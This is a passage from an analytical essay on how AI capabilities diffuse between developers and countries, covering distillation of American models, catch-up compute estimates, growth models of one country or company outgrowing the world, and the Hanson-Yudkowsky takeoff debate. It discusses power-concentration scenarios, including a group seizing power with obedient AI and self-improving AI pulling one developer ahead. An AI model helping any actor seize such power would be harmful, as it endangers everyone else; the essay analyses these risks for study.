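The accusers haven't published the account records they hold. They also have an interest in the outcome, since they compete with the companies they accuse and Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls. The closest thing to an independent check is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

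Reuters found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, two months after o1's first release, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected o1 answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

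These documents confirm that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and that a few thousand good answers can be useful, but they don't confirm the covert campaigns or their size. They also don't settle how much distillation helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too.

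### How fast an old capability gets cheaper

*Catch-up algorithmic progress* is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that someone has already reached. It includes gains from every channel above and from followers' own discoveries. This rate matters more to a follower with few chips than progress at the frontier, because it determines how soon the follower can match the leader's current capabilities.

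Older work suggests that the compute needed falls about 3-fold a year. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is 2.8-fold, based on models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3-fold based on the prices of open models.

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis from December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, reaches a much higher figure. It works as follows:

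1. Choose a score on Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks.
2. Find the first model to reach that score and estimate its training compute.
3. Find each later model that reached the score with less compute than any before it.
4. Fit a line through these models to see how fast the compute needed has fallen.
5. Repeat for other scores and combine the results.

The median result is a 16-fold fall each year. An average that gives more weight to scores with better data is about 60-fold. But the results for individual scores range from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold, so neither summary is precise. The analysis's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

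Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. For this pair, the training compute needed for a given level of performance fell at a rate of about 40-fold a year.

#### Why the estimates differ

The older estimate covers only *pre-training*, the main run in which a model learns from large amounts of text. MIRI's also includes improvements in post-training, which have been large since 2023, and models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones. MIRI's estimate therefore measures how few resources someone would need to get the same result by any means, rather than only how much the methods have improved.

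Some of the difference probably isn't progress. Newer models may be better prepared for the particular benchmarks. Many of them also reason for longer before they answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. And the starting point can be too high if the first model to reach a score was inefficient. Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the scores, but about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with roughly a tenth of the estimated training compute, a drop too large to be explained by a week of progress in training efficiency.

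A commenter raised this last problem and suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 caused the high figures. Without those two models, the average dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The two sides ended up with similar predictions for one score over the next year. The analysis predicted a 20-fold fall, and the commenter predicted about 13-fold.

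*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used nearly the same method with Epoch's index and found a median of about 10-fold a year and a range of 2-fold to 400-fold. It treats this as a rough check because compute is known for so few models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed falls several-fold a year, possibly 10-fold or more. The evidence therefore favours a catch-up rate well above 3-fold a year, but doesn't distinguish well between 10-fold and 60-fold.

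The table shows how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would take to train a model as capable as the leader's current one, using the best methods available to followers.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | If the follower's compute stays the same | If it grows 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 11 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

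If compute is growing, the 16-fold and 60-fold rates fit the measured lags of roughly four to eight months. This fit only weakly supports those rates, because a follower with more than a tenth of the leader's compute could have the same lag at a slower rate.

Epoch AI also suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. If so, a follower's progress may depend heavily on data that stronger models produced, and losing access to those models could lower its catch-up rate towards the older estimates.

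### A follower that copies part of the gap each month

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026, the economist Li Gan models diffusion with a simple equation. The follower's progress each month is

own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability),

where *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy, and one that has nearly caught up has little.

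In a simplified model, research speed is constant and capability is measured in months of the leader's progress. A follower six months behind has a gap of 6 units and keeps pace if it gains 1 unit a month. Suppose 0.2 units come from its own research and 0.8 from copying, so copying closes about 13% of the gap each month. Suppose the leader then stops advancing.

| Months after the leader stops | Gap left | Copied per month | Own research per month |
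|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The follower was six months behind but takes 12 months to catch up, because copying slows as the gap closes, until the follower is advancing only through its own research. In general, catching up takes ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops (4 in this case).

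Gan's full model adds compute that doubles every six months and research that speeds up as AI becomes more capable. In its illustrative calibration, the follower is six months behind the leader, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and closes 10.6% of the gap each month. If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in 12 months.

These figures are inputs to a scenario and results calculated from them, not estimates for any real country or developer. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the amount of diffusion that makes the two consistent, so the 81% follows from an assumed catch-up time. The share also depends on the lag. With constant research speed and the same catch-up time, a four-month lag would imply that 94% of the follower's progress came from diffusion, and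 an eight-month lag would imply 58%.

Two followers with the same lag can pose very different threats to a leader that pauses, or give a coalition very different amounts of help, because they catch up at different speeds. If a follower is six months behind and gets only 41% of its progress from diffusion, it catches a stopped leader in 7.6 months. If it is six months behind but has the leader's compute and copies nothing, it catches up in 4.4 months. That is less than its lag because compute has grown since the leader covered the same ground.

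The slowdown depends on how Gan models copying. If every discovery leaked after exactly six months, a follower that relied entirely on leaks would catch up six months after the leader stopped advancing, without slowing near the end. Published papers and open weights work somewhat like this. Practical know-how probably fits Gan's equation better, since the last few tricks may be the hardest to learn from outside.

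### What has slowed diffusion so far?

A leader can make its outputs harder to copy. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards cut the data collected by distillers by about 90 to 99%. Anthropic also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. This is early evidence from the company itself, but it suggests that a determined developer can prevent most of this data collection on its own platform.

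Followers can then copy another leader instead. According to anonymous sources, DeepSeek and Moonshot responded by turning to OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models, though no public records confirm this. If this is true, one leader's secrecy mostly moved the copying to another, and leading developers would have to restrict access together to slow it much. Even that might not be enough, since Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy records of ordinary customers' conversations with the models.

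Security against theft is harder to judge. Outsiders usually don't hear about failed attempts or undetected thefts, and a follower that stole a model could present the result as its own research. But theft is the only channel that can transfer an unreleased model, so it should matter more if leaders stop releasing their best systems.

#### Export controls

American export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China. They mainly slow the follower's own research, although a developer also needs chips to train on copied outputs. In Gan's scenario, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, while halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. Gan doesn't model how hard or expensive it would be to achieve either change.

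Anthropic argues that the controls have worked, citing Chinese executives who name the chip shortage as a main constraint, but it also describes large gaps. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal as of May 2026 because the law covered selling chips but not renting them remotely. On 16 November 2026, the American government said it would tighten the controls further.

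Anthropic attributes the small lag of Chinese models to distillation and evasion of controls. This argument is hard to test because Anthropic can count a large lag as evidence that the controls work and a small one as evidence that China is evading them. A fairer test would be whether the lag grows once distillation becomes harder. If Anthropic's safeguards work as well as it says and other developers adopt similar ones, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following year. If the lag doesn't grow, distillation probably mattered less than Anthropic and the American agencies believe.

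Any fixed limit on chips also weakens with time. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, developers could eventually train one on small clusters that nobody monitors. If that requirement falls 16-fold a year, a follower limited to a hundredth of the leader's current compute could match the leader's current model in 20 months, compared with just over four years if it falls 3-fold a year.

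#### Keeping the best models private

Nobody can distil a model they can't query. Anthropic said the distillation campaigns it had found targeted its generally available models, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions only one distillation case involving the company's strongest model classes, Fable and Mythos.

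Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and in July Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at hacking. This is consistent with withholding a model slowing diffusion, but three months is a short time, and Moonshot may have been behind for other reasons. Anthropic also held back its most capable systems for only about two months, because it released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June.

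A leader that withholds its best model loses sales, which has limited this kind of secrecy so far. If the model became more valuable for the leader's own research than as a product, the leader would have less reason to release it. Withholding it would hurt a coalition trying to restrain the leader, because the members would lose a source of knowledge and their best chance to see what the leader can do. They lose the same things when a careful developer withholds a model to prevent misuse.

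### Why copying can't put a follower in front

Copying works differently when the leader keeps moving. In the simplified model, the gap settles at

(leader's speed − follower's own research speed) / *δ*.

Suppose the leader advances 1 unit a month, while the follower gains 0.2 units from its own research and closes 13% of the gap by copying. The gap then stays at about 6 units. Halving the rate of copying eventually doubles the gap to 12, though it reaches only about 9.3 after a year. If copying stops, the gap keeps growing indefinitely.

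More diffusion brings the follower closer to the leader but can't put it ahead, because once it catches up it has nothing left to copy. The follower can pass the leader only if its own research is faster than the leader's progress. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when the two are equally capable. The leader normally spends half its compute on improving its models, but could cut that share to just under 1% and still stay ahead.

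Real capability isn't a single number, so followers could overtake the leader by combining knowledge that no single developer had. The model leaves out this partial exception. A follower could copy coding skill from one company and mathematical skill from another, add something of its own, and end up with a better AI model overall than either. Three followers that shared their separate discoveries could do the same. The leader can also learn from the followers, especially if they publish their work or release their AI models openly.

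Diffusion therefore mainly affects how far behind a coalition's members are when they begin to act together. In the example with 40 units of compute against 20 + 20 + 20, copying could keep each follower close enough for the coalition's larger total to matter. To overtake the leader, the three would have to do faster research with their 60 units than the leader does with its 40, unless the leader slowed down.

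## When does a head start grow, and when does it shrink?

A head start grows when larger developers or countries have a higher percentage growth rate than smaller ones, and shrinks when they have a lower one. Suppose growth speeds up with size, and a leader has 40 units of effective compute while three followers have 20 each. The leader can go from having twice as much as each follower to having eleven times as much. But if the followers pooled everything at the start, they would have 60 units and outgrow the leader.

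### One equation with three outcomes

Let x be how much a developer has of something that helps it get more, such as money, chips or effective compute. A simple equation for its growth is

x′ = k·x^p

where x′ is the amount it gains per year, k is how efficiently it turns what it has into more, and p is how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing by x gives a percentage growth rate of k·x^(p − 1).

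When p = 1, the percentage growth rate is the same at every size, as in a bank account with fixed interest, so a leader with twice as much as a follower continues to have twice as much. When p is above 1, the percentage rate rises with size, and the ratio of leader to follower grows. When p is below 1, the percentage rate falls with size, and the ratio tends towards 1 if both sides have the same k.

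Biologists use this equation for molecules that copy themselves. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) gives the usual names for the three outcomes: "survival of everybody" for p below 1, "survival of the fittest" for p = 1 and "survival of the common" for p above 1. At p = 1, the molecule with the highest k eventually takes over, however little of it there was at the start. Above 1, a molecule with a large enough head start can beat one with a higher k.

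When p is below 1, the long-run ratio between two competitors' sizes equals the ratio of their efficiencies, k, raised to the power 1/(1 − p), whatever sizes they started at. At p = 0.5, a leader twice as efficient as its followers ends up four times the size of each, so with three followers it has 57% of the total. Diminishing returns therefore protect followers only if they are about as efficient as the leader.

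"Survival of everybody" is also an overstatement. In the simple equation, the percentage growth rate rises without limit as x approaches zero, so no type can ever disappear. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) directly models the cause of the slowdown, which is that molecules of the same type pair up and can't copy themselves while paired. In this model, slow copiers do die out. If one type avoids pairing and grows exponentially, any increase in the total amount goes to that type, and the amounts of the others stay the same.

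Molecules are only an analogy for AI developers, but an AI leader might also escape a limit that still slows its followers, for example by automating work that they need people to do. Its share would then grow even if every follower had diminishing returns and no developer had p above 1.

### The 40-unit leader at p = 2

At p = 2, the solution of the equation is

x(t) = x0 / (1 − k·x0·t)

where x0 is the starting amount. Take k = 0.0025, so that the leader grows at 10% a year to begin with and each follower at 5%. If the followers stay separate, the contest goes as follows. The last column gives the fraction of their strength that the followers could lose by pooling in that year and still be level with the leader.

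| Year | Leader | Each follower | Followers together | Loss they could afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| 3 | 57 | 24 | 71 | 19% |
| 5 | 80 | 27 | 80 | 0% |
| 9 | 400 | 36 | 109 | Already behind |

By year 9, the leader's share of the total has risen from 40% to 79%. The formula gives the leader an infinite amount in year 10, which can't happen, so its growth must slow down before then. Each follower stays ten years behind the leader throughout, reaching the leader's starting amount of 40 units in year 10.

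If the followers pool fully at the start, they have 60 units and grow at 15% a year. They reach 600 units in year 6, when the leader has 100.

The followers can therefore win by pooling only until year 5, while their combined compute still exceeds the leader's. The share of compute they can lose to pooling and still stay ahead shrinks every year. By the rough estimate in an earlier section, linking three sites to train one model wastes about 19% of their compute. That loss would leave the followers comfortably ahead in year 0 but barely ahead in year 3.

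How much pooling helps depends on p. The next table shows the leader's share of the total if the followers stay separate and if they pool at the start. The share is measured after the leader has grown tenfold in the first case, and after the coalition has grown tenfold in the second.

| p | Leader's share, followers separate | Leader's share, followers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 47% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
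| 1.2 | 49% | 35% |
| 2 | 79% | 14% |

At p = 0.5, the followers gain a larger share by staying separate, because a small project grows faster for its size than a large one. Three separate followers tend towards three quarters of the total, while one merged follower tends towards half. At p = 1, pooling makes no difference to growth, so the followers can wait to pool until they need to act together. When p is above 1, they lose their majority if they wait, though much more slowly at p = 1.2 than at p = 2.

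It is hard to tell which p fits AI developers. OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's total in 2025, which could be because larger developers grow faster or because OpenAI has a higher k. One year of one company's growth is too little evidence to tell which.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, applies the p = 2 equation to national economies. Their output has doubled roughly every 30 years in recent history. He expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, because a country could then spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth as much as he does.

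Davidson imagines a leader whose output is 50% larger than its rival's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If both economies follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, the leader is still 14 years ahead, but that is now seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as its rival and more than 99% of their combined output. Davidson goes on to consider four objections.

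The first is trade. Countries that trade freely grow as one bloc, so a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share on its own. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would have over 70% of world output. The same increase would give China two thirds. The comparison is weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and only brought it from 1% to 8%. It is more plausible that the United States could outgrow the rest together with its allies, since that bloc already has a majority of world output.

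The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Without ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, the United States would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Davidson answers that if ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of the total. It could also stop trading gradually, and a few weeks or months of slower growth would matter little once output was doubling every year or faster. Threatening to stop might even be enough to win trade terms that kept it ahead.

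That answer depends on both sides losing about equally. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and the rest have 40%. If ending trade cuts the leader's output to a third and everyone else's to a half, each side is left with 20% of the original world output, and the leader has lost its majority. A coalition that controls a few essential products could therefore resist a larger economy, as long as all its members refuse to sell.

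The third objection, which Davidson finds fairly convincing, is that technology diffuses. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover, and the leader's own companies would help them. AI can supply plenty of thinking, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside any one country. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems to, say, German manufacturers, who would use them to build robots in Germany, and those robots would then build more robots there.

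Banning such sales would make the country poorer in the short run but give it a larger share of future output. Davidson sees two ways a country might accept that sacrifice. A small group that had seized power could use obedient AI systems to run the government and economy, and block any trade that helped others catch up. Or the United States and its allies could extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

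Copying also has to be fast enough to narrow the lead. If followers have AI nearly as good as the leader's, it should speed up their copying, just as the leader's AI speeds up its research. If only the leader has such AI, the followers' human engineers may take months to understand a product that is obsolete by the time they can make it.

The last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who see this coming might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop half its economy from breaking away. Blocs might also use AI to make binding promises, or take the risk.

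The precedent is more dangerous for the coalition in the example than for a country. After the three followers beat the leader, any two of them have 40 units against the third's 20. A follower that expects to be the one left out has less reason to join the coalition.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but it or its bloc would need more than half of world output and a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He also leaves out the possibility that others would use force to stop the leader.

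The lead also might not last. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and others could catch up. To prevent this, it could claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is still unclaimed. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system's energy would keep its share even after others had all its technology. Davidson leaves open how much being first helps in space, and so whether the country could claim more than its existing share.

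### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks it is unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, then protecting its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging rivals.

It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before its rivals caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. Davidson generously supposes that the company buys $1 trillion worth and has nine months left. If its machines can copy themselves fast enough to double in number every month, the company would have $512 trillion worth by the end of that time.

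He estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AI reached the human level, so nine doublings would take about nine years. In a later note, he says the outcome is more plausible than he had thought, because the company could start with AI that had already improved itself well past the human level.

This is demanding, given the measured lags between AI developers. If rivals were four to eight months behind and the company could use all of that time, its capital would have to double every two to four weeks. A government that saw a company building industrial power on this scale would also have strong security reasons to stop it.

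### Can a lead widen without self-improving AI?

Davidson's argument uses a single quantity, output. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models three gaps between a leading and a following bloc: the quality of their technology (Δx), how widely they use AI in their economies (Δz), and their hardware (Δh). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means that the blocs are level, and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The gaps change each year by

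Δx′ = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

Δz′ = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δh′ = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

where Δy is the gap in income. If investment responds quickly, Δy is simply Δx + Δz as long as hardware isn't scarce. The ranges below are the ones that Sytsma uses in his simulations.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
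| λx | How fast a technology gap closes (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI widely improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
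| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

Sytsma calls a lead a *decisive economic advantage* when these feedbacks widen it on their own and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time.

One might expect this to require AI that improves itself, which would make λx positive. But suppose that hardware is plentiful, the temporary head start is over, and both λx and λz are negative, so that each gap would close on its own. The lead still widens if

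βρ > λx·λz.

The left side shows a loop in which wide use produces data and experience that improve the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. The right side shows the forces that close the gaps.

When λx and λz are both −0.2, the right side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the lead widens. After 20 years, a leader that started 10% ahead in both technology and deployment has twice the follower's level of each, and its income advantage has grown from 1.2-fold to about 4-fold. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the lead shrinks. After 20 years, the same leader is only about 1% ahead in each.

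This is closely related to the p equation. When two competitors are nearly level, that equation also makes the log of their ratio grow or shrink in proportion to its size, at (p − 1) times their current growth rate. If p = 2 and both competitors grow 10% a year, this log gap also grows 10% a year, as in the example with β = ρ = 0.3. The gap between two economies can therefore grow as if p were above 1, even though no single part of either economy improves itself.

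#### When hardware runs short

A shortage of chips, data centres or electricity weakens this loop, because experience comes only from the AI that a country can actually run. But the leader can also spend its extra income on hardware. With fast investment, the lead then widens if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

With λx and λh at −0.2, this requires β above 0.2 if μ = 0.1, but above 13 if μ = 0.003, far outside the range Sytsma considers. He matches μ = 0.1 to spending 10% of national output a year on AI infrastructure, a wartime level, and μ = 0.003 to spending about 0.3%, roughly the current level of cloud spending. On these assumptions, a leader would have to spend at least several percent of its output on hardware before reinvestment alone could make its lead permanent.

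Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario shows how a hardware shortage can prevent divergence. All three λ values are −0.15, with β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.05. The lead would widen if hardware were plentiful (0.08 > 0.0225), but it shrinks when hardware is scarce (0.01 < 0.015). It shrinks so slowly that it would eventually take about 30 years to halve, so even a shrinking lead can outlast any emergency in which a coalition would need to act.

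Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap, but a lead still widens if technology and deployment already reinforce each other strongly enough.

### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Because nobody knows the right values for these quantities, Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above and ran the model 4,000 times. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and investment was either fast or slow. He recorded how often the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades to get that far ahead.

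| Length of head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The lead eventually closed in about a fifth of the runs. In the rest, it was growing but hadn't reached 100-fold, and the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 30% higher than the follower's. A longer head start made the gap larger but hardly changed whether it was growing.

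Of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware produced the gap in 80 of the others, and the loop between use and technology in only 2. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs reached the gap in three years.

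#### How much the ranges determine

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges, above all the range for λx, and Sytsma stresses that they aren't probabilities of what will happen. Drawing λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50 makes it positive in about 2,500 runs, five eighths of the total. In this model a lead always widens when λx is positive, so most of the divergence comes from the choice of range. About 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of those with a negative one.

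The top of the range is also doubtful. Sytsma gets it by estimating how much faster the leader's technology would advance each year if only the leader had automated its AI research. But a constant extra speed belongs in φ, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap, so the leader pulls away faster the further ahead it gets. The difference matters because a speed advantage ends when the follower automates its research too, while a positive λx keeps widening the gap.

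At the fast end of Sytsma's range, diffusion halves the technology gap in about 2.3 years, a figure he bases on how quickly older research loses its value. AI developers seem to copy each other faster than that, since DeepSeek matched the first version of OpenAI's o1 in four months. In Gan's scenario from the previous section, copying alone would halve a gap in about six months. At that rate, λx would be about −1.3, and the example with β = ρ = 0.3, where the gap was widening, would converge instead. Sytsma's range isn't unreasonable for countries, because whole economies may well absorb technology more slowly than AI companies copy models, but it is a poor guide to a contest between developers.

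Almost no runs were driven by use and technology alone, even though the condition βρ > λx·λz is easy to meet. With λx and λz in the middle of their negative ranges, about 85% of random pairs of β and ρ satisfy it. Such runs were rare because growing use soon ran into a shortage of hardware in the simulations. If that is realistic, followers who control the supply of chips have more influence over the outcome than followers who only have good models.

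### How much early action helped

Sytsma then asked whether the follower could prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. He tried two policies. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research, its learning from deployment and its hardware growth, for example through chip controls. "Ecosystem containment" restricts where the leader can sell and use its AI, through measures such as technical standards and procurement rules. He tested weak, medium and strong versions of each policy, and kept each in force until the end of the 20 years.

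| Policy, begun at a fivefold gap | Prevented, with self-reinforcing technology | Prevented, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Where technology reinforced itself, even strong denial usually only delayed the 100-fold gap, by 1.3 years on average. If the follower began strong denial while the gap was still small, it prevented the 100-fold gap in about a quarter of these cases, roughly twice as many as when it began at a fivefold gap.

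Sytsma's results only partly support his conclusion that early, weak action works better than strong action taken later. When the leader's technology was not self-reinforcing, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it prevented three times as many cases as weak denial. A follower facing such a leader can wait a little for better evidence without losing much if it can act forcefully afterwards, but waiting is riskier if it can manage only a weak response.

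Sytsma's simulations also leave out retaliation and the trade that the follower would lose by adopting these policies. A real follower could deny the leader chips only if it controlled part of the supply. He assumes that AI systems do what their owners intend, so the results apply to a rivalry between governments but not directly to a misaligned AI.

### When the follower is really several actors

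Davidson and Sytsma both treat each bloc as a single actor. Davidson asks whether a bloc might later break up, but Sytsma leaves out alliances and third parties, so his simulations don't include the difficulty of holding a coalition together.

In the 40-unit example, this assumption determines which side is ahead. The leader has twice as much as each of the three followers, so feedback that widens leads favours it if they count as separate. If they count as one bloc, they have 50% more than the leader, and the same feedback favours them. Strong feedback therefore favours whichever side first combines its resources into one growing whole, even if the other side is more advanced. A single owner has an advantage here because its resources are already combined.

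The followers would have to agree on the threat, accept the losses from combining and turn down the leader's offers of a separate deal, all before their majority disappears. At p = 2, they have five years to do this if the leader starts out growing at 10% a year, and six months if it starts out growing at 100% a year.

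## Would automating AI research let one developer pull away?

If AI systems could do AI research, each improvement in a developer's software would also increase its research capacity, because the same chips could run more or better copies of those systems. The leader might then get far ahead before the followers had agreed on anything. By one estimate, this process is slightly more likely than not to speed itself up, though a shortage of chips for experiments could stop it. Even if it did speed up, a lead of a week or two would probably not be decisive, but a lead of four to eight months could be, and that is about what many followers have to make up today.

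### One project or a whole economy?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their blogs about whether very fast AI progress would happen in one system or across many. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself until it was far smarter than anything else around. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting this to take weeks or hours, not years or decades. Hanson also thought growth could become much faster, but he expected many firms and AI systems to share it by trading with one another.

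Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which improves the tools it uses to improve its tools and keeps the results private until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart understood in 1962 how computers could help people build better computers, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but a few years later he had lost most of his funding. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

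Hanson had made a related point in a 2006 mailing-list message, *Two draft papers*. People share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with others, yet one person working alone invents very little compared with the whole economy. He argued that an isolated AI would therefore need an enormous advantage in sharing ideas internally.

Yudkowsky replied that AI systems would find it hard to trade improvements. Two systems with different designs might both learn what an apple is but store that knowledge in forms the other couldn't read. A system could change its own code much more easily than it could trade the change to a system built differently, so most gains would stay with the system that made them. He also doubted that more researchers could replace better or faster ones, arguing that ten thousand people working for a year can't do what a hundred people can do in a hundred years.

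Hanson answered that new technologies start out in many incompatible styles and then converge, and that groups with shared standards usually beat loners. He also called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence.

Yudkowsky and Hanson have both been partly wrong so far. Nearly all leading developers use the transformer, and they can train their models on each other's outputs, so improvements spread more easily than Yudkowsky expected. But today's models learn mostly from huge amounts of text, which counts against Hanson's view of how people would build AI. This evidence doesn't settle whether automating AI research would let one developer pull away, because AI systems don't yet do most of the research.

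Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what would decide whether one developer could pull away. Hanson listed factors that widen the winner's margin, such as unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and others that narrow it, such as leaks and shared standards. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement. Automated research would increase that speed.

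### Can progress be gradual and still leave everyone behind?

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano as having taken over Hanson's side of the argument with a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano's case runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people are trying to build AI that speeds up research and the economy.
2. Before anyone builds a system that does this extremely well, someone will probably build one that does it slightly less well.
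3. The slightly worse system will already be valuable, so people will use it widely and progress will speed up.
4. By the time the better system arrives, its rivals will be nearly as good, and it will have only a small advantage over them.

He expressed this as a prediction that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

The usual objection is that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have developed space travel. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a modest change in a mind can produce a huge change in its abilities. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to invent technology, whereas developers aim for useful abilities throughout and will notice partial success. This is a good reply as long as partial success at research is useful. If an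 AI can do 90% of a research project but leaves people with the slowest 10%, automating that last part could matter much more than automating the rest.

Gradual progress can still be fast. In an earlier model by Tom Davidson, it takes about three years to get from AI that can do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

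#### Kokotajlo's argument from secrecy

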